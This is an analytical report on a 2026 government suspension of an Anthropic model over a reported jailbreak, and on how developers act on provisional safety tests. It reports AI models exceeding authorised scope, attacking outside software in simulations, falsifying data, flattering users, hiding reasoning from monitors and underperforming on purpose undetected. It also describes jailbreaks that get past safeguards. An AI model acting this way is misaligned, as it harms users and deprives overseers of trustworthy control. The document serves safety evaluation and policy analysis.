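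David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the administration's side on X on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a way around the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. The administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the administration then "reluctantly" imposed the controls.

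Anthropic itself had said that models of this class were too dangerous for general release. Fable 5 was different because of its safeguards, so officials had good reason to worry about a hole in them two days after launch. Kahn (2026) points out in *Fortune* that the model had to find the flaws before it could repair them, so an attacker could use the same method to look for a way in. Officials also couldn't take back anything a hacker learned while they waited, whereas they could lift an export control later, as they did.

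A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the suspension would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated. The government may have had another reason that it didn't give Anthropic. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the White House never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

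### Anthropic's case

Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, one that unlocks a specific behaviour and little else. It had seen the technique used to find a small number of minor flaws that were already public and that other available models could also find. In the weeks before launch, outside testers, including the US government and Britain's AISI, had helped Anthropic attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None had found a universal jailbreak.

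Anthropic had also warned at launch that it couldn't make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, no leading developer could release anything. It still said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release date several times and heard no objection.

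The complaint about verbal evidence is a bit weaker than it sounds. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding, and by the evening of 12 June Anthropic had also reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the directive. But Anthropic had to guess that this was the right report, and it couldn't respond to any further evidence the government might have.

In its statement that evening, Anthropic didn't say whether Amodei had refused to fix the flaw. He may have refused to withdraw the model while his staff were still working out whether there was anything to fix, and an official on the phone might have taken that as a flat refusal.

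### What the tests on other models showed

Amazon's report is still not public, and much of the technical account comes from Anthropic. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, some weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models it tested on the exploit could produce the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

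Those results are good evidence that Amazon hadn't shown Fable 5 doing anything unusual, but weaker evidence that the technique was harmless. If even Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit, the task was too easy to show what a stronger model might do with the same kind of prompt. A better test would have used the technique on flaws that only Mythos can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it doesn't describe such a test.

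Anthropic also gave the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She co-wrote the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that Amazon's researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code they had planted flaws in, and that they needed several manual steps to turn the model's output into scripts for testing the repairs. She considers this ordinary defensive work that any good model should do.

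Anthropic chose Moussouris, but she said she wasn't being paid, according to an *Atlantic* article quoted by Willison (2026). She also wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report, which suggests that most signatories of an open letter opposing the controls had not read it. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised the letter that weekend, and nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They asked Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the controls, and argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

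Moussouris says her colleagues signed the letter without having read the report. Many of them use other models at work, so they could speak with authority about what those models can do. But the 150 signatures added very little to her review as evidence of what Amazon had found. SC Media quotes Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, as saying that the letter's statements "contradict each other". Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who opposed the controls, complained that some signatories had earlier presented Mythos as a threat and were now playing down its abilities.

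In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, Stamos thought officials were alarmed by Fable 5's ability to write a "proof of concept", code showing that a flaw is exploitable. Such code can help an attacker, but he said only the Mythos models could turn it into a fully autonomous attack. He added that Amazon wasn't claiming to have made Fable 5 find all the flaws in a large system such as Linux.

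### The government's evidence

Just Security wrote after the shutdown that the government had not published the order, its reasons or the legal basis. Reporters obtained the letter anyway, but Gizmodo found no mention of cybersecurity in it, and it contained nothing about the jailbreak that readers could check. A Harvard Law Review blog essay points out that Lutnick cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but restricted foreigners from every country. He didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

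*How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026) reports that an official later said the government had run its own tests once it became clear that the issue needed attention. The official didn't say whether the tests came before or after the directive, and the government doesn't appear to have published the results. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a House committee that the controls had not gone through an interagency review and that the law didn't require one (S&P Global, 2026).

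Anthropic and the official have also given different accounts of what the government's experts concluded. Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". The official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had judged Anthropic's first fixes inadequate and made it do more. Both accounts could be true, since safeguards can be strong overall and still have a specific weakness. But one comes from the company under restriction and the other from an unnamed official defending the restriction, so CAISI's own written assessment would be better evidence than either.

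### The fix and its price

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Requests to Fable 5 that the classifier blocks go to the weaker Opus 4.8, and the user is notified. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless requests are now flagged more often during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure.

Even a small error rate could affect many people. Suppose one coding request in 10,000 is a real attempt to misuse the model, and the classifier catches 99% of those but also flags 1% of innocent requests. These rates are invented, apart from the 99% catch rate. In a million requests, the classifier would block 99 misuse attempts and about 10,000 harmless requests, so roughly 99% of the blocks would affect innocent users. Most of those users would get a somewhat worse answer from Opus 4.8.

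Moussouris had predicted that any fix would only weaken the model for defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she says it did, and that organisations without access to Mythos will suffer most. She also expects other American developers to tighten their safeguards to avoid similar treatment. If she's right about the technique, the government obtained a fix for something that didn't need fixing. The new classifier would be worth its drawbacks only if the technique could also have been used to reach more dangerous abilities, and nobody has publicly tested whether it could.

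### Scoring the jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had no agreed scale for comparing their views of the flaw. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds the scores to give a level from 0 to 4. Each level is several times more serious than the one below. The right-hand column applies the criteria to what is publicly known about Amazon's finding.

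| Criterion | What it measures | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | None, if Anthropic's tests are right |
| Breadth | How many targets or types of attack it works on | Several flaws and one exploit; unknown beyond that |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Simple wording, but several manual steps, and the result was test scripts |
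| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could learn the technique | Low if only trusted people knew it, but it was easy to stumble on; high once the press described it |

Under Anthropic's draft rules, a finding that scores zero for capability gain is rated level 0, "informational", whatever it scores on the other three criteria. Amazon's finding would therefore be level 0. The rule applies the marginal-risk argument, which in this case depends entirely on tests run by the company whose product was at stake.

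The draft lets assessors raise a level when the score seems to understate the risk, for example when the problem has no quick fix. Moussouris defended Fable 5 by claiming that nobody could meaningfully fix this behaviour, but under this rule her claim could count towards a higher level.

The score also depends on when someone makes the assessment. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak leads a model to discover Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious before then, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

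A scale like this would mostly have helped officials see which question to ask on 11 June. To fill in the first row, they would have had to try the same task on other models. However, none of the four criteria covers how sure the assessor is, so an unchecked guess and a thoroughly tested finding could get the same score.

### Anthropic's promises to share

When Anthropic announced the end of the controls, it also promised to share more information with the government. It will give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, and will assign staff to help test them. If it finds a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will quickly investigate and assess the problem and notify the government, then share the new safeguards so that others can test them. It will also show officials its threat reports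 before publishing them.

The promise on jailbreaks has no deadline, and Anthropic decides which ones are significant. On its draft scale, the finding that led to the suspension would be only informational, so Anthropic might not have to report a similar one. The promise also covers what users do with a model but not what the model does unprompted, so it wouldn't clearly apply to the false visa applications Anthropic disclosed in October. Anthropic did say that such rules should become law and apply equally to all leading developers.

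### What went wrong

Critics of the suspension could fault Amazon's decision to share an unverified finding, the informal way the finding reached the government, the lack of a comparison with other models, or the breadth of the response. The evidence for each criticism is quite different.

There is little evidence that sharing early was the mistake. Amazon told the developer first, according to Herrera and Nolan, and its central claim was correct. Jassy also told Bessent that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including other developers', which gave officials a reason to look at GPT-5.5 before restricting Fable 5. As an investor, Amazon had little to gain from the suspension, which hurt a company in which it owned a large stake. Some Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched", and other companies that fear the same reaction may not report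 the flaws they find.

The informal route did more damage. A technical finding passed from researchers to a chief executive, then to the Treasury secretary, and then to the officials who confronted Anthropic. By Anthropic's account, those officials described it only verbally. Someone could drop a qualification at each step, and Jassy's point about other models seems to have been lost. The government already had CAISI, whose staff could have read the report and rerun the tests. A written report to CAISI, copied to Anthropic, would have let all three discuss the same evidence on Friday morning and left a record of who contacted whom. A phone call is still a reasonable way to get attention in an emergency, if the report follows within hours.

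The missing comparison with other models is a more serious fault. Anthropic had found by Friday evening that other public models could discover the same flaws. The act-or-wait calculation would usually favour running such a quick check first. Amazon's report may have already contained part of the comparison, because Moussouris says the researchers had also given the task to Opus, a weaker Anthropic model. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't reach the level of Mythos. That compares the models' general abilities, but the report was about what one technique could get Fable 5 to do.

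A comparison might not have changed the decision, though. Officials who believed the safeguards were failing could have replied that a flaw in the safeguards is worse when the model is very capable than when it is weaker. That objection is fair, and it would have justified a day or two of harder tests.

The evidence is strongest against the breadth of the response. The directive covered every foreign user, including those in allied countries, and in practice every American user too. Hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5, according to the MP Al Carns. The safety margin of Anthropic's classifiers is adjustable, so the company could have made them stricter for coding requests while it trained a new one, and left the model available for everything else. Officials say they first asked for a fix or a withdrawal. But when Amodei called Lutnick that night to say that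 the letter would take the models offline, Lutnick answered that this was the goal, according to the official who spoke to Axios.

The inclusion of Mythos 5 in the suspension is especially hard to explain by Amazon's finding. The technique got around safeguards on Fable 5, whereas Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and only vetted organisations could use it. Taking it away from them did nothing to fix the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, and it deprived defenders of their best tool for finding flaws. Defense One (2026) reports that the open letter's signatories wanted future enforcement to give companies "appropriate time" to fix problems. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that Senator Mark Warner, who accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, also called for clear rules and consistent standards.

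### The quarrel before the report

The suspension makes more sense as the latest move in a longer dispute. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to allow the Pentagon unrestricted lawful use of its models, because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic is challenging in court.

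A second dispute concerned access to Mythos. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* summarises a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic showed officials a list of 111 organisations it planned to give access to, then disclosed that about 50 others already had it. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic says Anthropic quickly cut off the company's access when asked. According to the *Post*, as relayed by Herrera and Nolan, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched.

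This would explain the speed of the decision, the inclusion of Mythos 5, the restriction on foreigners, and a legal citation about military intelligence, none of which Amazon's report explains. But the *Post*'s sources were anonymous, and its owner, Jeff Bezos, is Amazon's executive chairman, so a story that makes Amazon's report less important is convenient for him. Sacks also denied that the Pentagon dispute had anything to do with the controls. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also on hold in early July while the company held daily technical talks about its release, which suggests that the administration was becoming stricter with developers in general.

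Distrust seems to have made officials less willing to wait for Anthropic's account, though it probably didn't create the concern about Fable 5. Anthropic's choice of Moussouris as reviewer may have made this worse. Kahn relays an Axios source who said the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat". Her politics don't affect whether GPT-5.5 can find the same flaws, and officials who doubted her could have asked CAISI to check.

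If the controls were already under discussion, Amazon's report may have determined their timing more than their content, and another incident could have prompted them a week later. The case would then be weaker evidence that early sharing leads governments to overreact. The drafting history of Lutnick's letter could show how much officials had decided before Jassy's call, but the government has not released it.

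## How developers use provisional test results in release decisions

Developers often have to decide whether to release a model before they finish testing it. If they have doubts about the model, they usually release it with extra safeguards, whereas American officials responded to doubts about Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 by forcing it offline. OpenAI and Anthropic have both followed a precautionary rule: if testing can't rule out a dangerous capability, the developer assumes the model has it and applies the stricter safeguards while testing continues.

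Anthropic explained in May 2025 that its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety commitments, required stricter safeguards both for models that had reached a danger threshold and for models it hadn't yet shown to be far enough below one. The burden was therefore on Anthropic to show that a model didn't need them. OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, has two main thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a High model could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat, while a Critical model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat.

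| Decision | What the developer knew | What it assumed | What later testing found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Tests hadn't settled whether it had reached the weapons threshold | It might have | Still ambiguous in February 2026 |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | No definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm | "High" in biology | Unconfirmed |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | No definitive evidence of High hacking ability | "High" in cybersecurity | OpenAI rated later models High; unclear for this one |
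| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Strong preliminary hacking results | Possibly "Critical" in cybersecurity | OpenAI's further tests said yes; outside tests gave partial support |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | It didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | It might do the same in public use | Unclear |

### A precaution with no end date

Anthropic could act quickly on Claude Opus 4 because it had built the safeguards in advance. It had thought its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, might need them. It found that the model didn't, but prepared them anyway for later models (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

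The safeguards were narrow. Classifiers blocked detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Anthropic didn't try to stop people from looking up the formula for sarin. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights. One limited how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems, so stealing the weights would take longer and staff would have more time to notice. Anthropic accepted that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate requests, and said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Weak evidence was enough to justify these safeguards, as it was for the narrower measure in the act-or-wait calculation.

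OpenAI did much the same two months later with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and use a computer. OpenAI classed it as High in biology without definitive evidence. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had activated safeguards anyway, including refusals and a system that flagged suspicious requests for expert review. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, praised this as good practice in *Risky Business*. In August, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same label for the same reason.

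A critical blog post, *ChatGPT Agent* (2025), pointed out that the system performed similarly to earlier models such as o3. OpenAI had released o3 three months earlier without the High label. The new label may therefore partly reflect a change in OpenAI's judgement rather than a jump in its models' capabilities.

Later testing didn't settle the matter for either company. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but that those tests weren't enough to show the risk was high. The company had supported the 2025 biology trial in the hope of better evidence, but found the results ambiguous and the tested models already out of date. It called this a "zone of ambiguity" and admitted that its uncertainty was a weak basis for asking other companies or governments to act.

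By September 2026, OpenAI was still classing its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, as High in biology as a precaution. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for the release, shows how much a test result can depend on one assumption. Astra answered 63% of questions correctly on a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, well below OpenAI's warning level of 80%. But it had declined to answer 16 of the questions fully, and a model that declines may still know the answer. OpenAI counted those 16 responses as correct, which raised the score to 90%, above the warning level.

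OpenAI was right to calculate the higher figure, since a safety test shouldn't reward a model for withholding answers it could give. OpenAI also warned that the test may have become too easy to be useful. When every new model receives the High label, the label still protects people but no longer helps distinguish more dangerous models from less dangerous ones.

### From "cannot rule out" to release

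OpenAI first applied the rule to hacking in February 2026, with its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. It again said, in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), that it had no definitive evidence that the model was High. By August it had assessed the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol as High, but that doesn't show the February model was. The original tests are unlikely to settle the question now, because OpenAI has retired two that it used for the High rating after newer models began to get nearly everything right.

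Astra moved through the process much faster. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it had concluded "last night", after a few days of tests, that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a broad goal.

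This was an unusually clear case of early sharing, because the judgement was labelled as provisional and nobody outside could yet buy the model. OpenAI also acted on the judgement. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, because a model this capable could do damage during testing, as its agents had at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after that breach, and it held back a large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August.

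On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra was Critical. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test in which models turn known flaws in the software that runs code on web pages into working attacks. This was weak evidence because the model had probably seen some of those flaws in training. In one task, according to OpenAI, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

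The strongest evidence came from long attempts on real software, during which OpenAI's experts supervised but gave no hints. Astra gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. It also broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts then realised that their copy of the browser lacked some of the defences in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt its attack, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. If OpenAI had published after the first 29 hours, it would have overstated what it had shown, though its conclusion would have been right.

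Irregular also tested Astra. According to OpenAI, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successes included attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven "Elite" challenges. OpenAI's definition of Critical requires success against "many" hardened systems, but its own experts described two. The Critical label is well supported but still leans towards caution, as the rule is meant to.

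OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with its advanced hacking features restricted to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. When asked to write code proving that a flaw is exploitable, Astra completes 2.4% of tasks with ordinary safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

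Once a developer assumes that a model is dangerous, the case for releasing it depends on its safeguards, and the evidence that they work is also provisional. On OpenAI's jailbreak tests for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers of protection would have to catch the requests Astra didn't refuse, about one in twelve.

### A claim that outside tests complicated

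OpenAI also called Astra its "most aligned model to date", meaning the one most likely to stay within its instructions. In one test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks and left a forbidden shortcut within reach. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the shortcut in about 55% of attempts at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did.

AISI got a less reassuring result from a different simulation, which OpenAI summarised in the system card. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't specify whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled out internet use. Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation, so AISI couldn't tell how it would behave in a real setting.

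On 28 September, The Next Web reported fuller results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). With OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, a pre-release version of Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's summary at launch had included no figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers couldn't have seen that the newer model was less safe on this test. AISI may not have had the comparison ready by then.

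The two tests' results are compatible, because a model can respect one kind of boundary and ignore another. OpenAI partly conceded this on 9 September, when it added a note to the system card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public launch of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Restricting the hacking features would have done little to fix this, since a model can exceed its instructions for any user. Outsiders would need failure rates for both versions to judge whether GPT-6.1 was worse than the previous version or OpenAI had become stricter.

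### When good numbers outweighed unease

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, even though some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The update had done well on automated tests, and users in a small trial had seemed to like it. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and later described these events in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

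The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. By 27 April OpenAI had seen enough of this behaviour to change the model's hidden instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, and the restoration took about 24 hours.

OpenAI knew that its measured results were good and that a few experienced people were uneasy. It assumed that the measurements covered what mattered, but it had no release test for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The sycophancy came partly from a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The small trial probably had the same weakness, because it also relied on what users liked.

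None of the testers explicitly reported sycophancy either; they were mostly worried about tone and style. An official would have had very little to act on in such a report. But OpenAI could have delayed the update for a week with almost no downside while someone worked out what felt wrong. It later called the release a mistake and promised to let qualitative concerns block a launch even when the numbers look good.

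The precautionary rule wouldn't have helped, because it applies only to dangers a developer has listed in advance. OpenAI had to rule out help with a bioweapon before release, but not sycophancy.

### What outside evaluators get to see

Outside evaluators could catch some of what a developer's own tests miss, but their access before a release has ranged from none to more than 20 working days. They also often have to choose between a version they can study properly and the one that people will use.

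Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It found so much scheming that it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card and said its own staff had seen similar behaviour. It attributed most of the behaviour, though not all, to a tendency to obey harmful instructions, which it hadn't yet fixed in the version Apollo tested. Apollo's warning was useful to Anthropic, but it couldn't show the public whether the fix had worked.

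Apollo had only three days to test a nearly final version of Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. In 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the setting, Astra's reasoning included the possibility that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that, with so little time and so much awareness of testing, the low rates weren't substantial evidence either way. AISI also ran short of time and couldn't finish testing whether Astra can evade monitoring while working as an agent.

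A developer could reduce this problem by giving evaluators an early version for several weeks, then letting them repeat the most important tests on the final version. This would be quick because the evaluators would already have built the tests.

More access can also mean less freedom to publish. For *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI let METR see the model's reasoning and answered questions about its training. METR used this information to judge that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose the kinds of catastrophic risk it had studied. In return, METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. Readers therefore had to trust that METR would have been able to publish a warning if it had reached a different conclusion.

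In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to use embedded evaluators, outside testers who work within the company. Dario Amodei made the commitment for Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Embedded evaluators could follow a model from its early versions to its release without waiting for the developer to choose what to send them. Their value, and that of the external auditors due under the White House accord, will depend on whether they can choose their own tests and publish results the company dislikes.

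### Who decides what the public sees

A developer that judges its own provisional results can also choose which of them to disclose. Outsiders cannot check some of its claims. *ChatGPT Agent* argues that OpenAI's standard for "High" security was so vague that a claim to have met it was "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". OpenAI's leaders used an internal report to decide that Astra's safeguards were sufficient. The company published only a summary of that report because the full version could help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold the full report from the public, but not from a vetted reviewer.

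Developers have published results that reflect badly on them. Anthropic published Apollo's advice not to deploy, and OpenAI disclosed that Astra was better than its predecessor at hiding its reasoning from monitors. In OpenAI's tests, Astra could deliberately underperform when told to, and the monitors usually missed it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists this among the most important facts about the launch.

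Admissions of weak safeguards are better evidence of candour than announcements of dangerous abilities. A company that calls its model too good at hacking for general release is also advertising the model, so the precautionary label may damage the company less than it seems to. Admitting that its monitors can fail is much more damaging.

Companies can also change their own rules. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy, partly because it thought some safeguards planned for more powerful models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic also promised risk reports every three to six months. In some circumstances, outside reviewers would see the reports with few or no redactions and comment publicly. Anthropic would appoint the reviewers, and it said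 its models at the time didn't yet require the review.

Reviewers who see only a finished report may not know which tests the developer left out. With a register of planned tests, they could see that a result was missing, even if the developer kept dangerous details secret.
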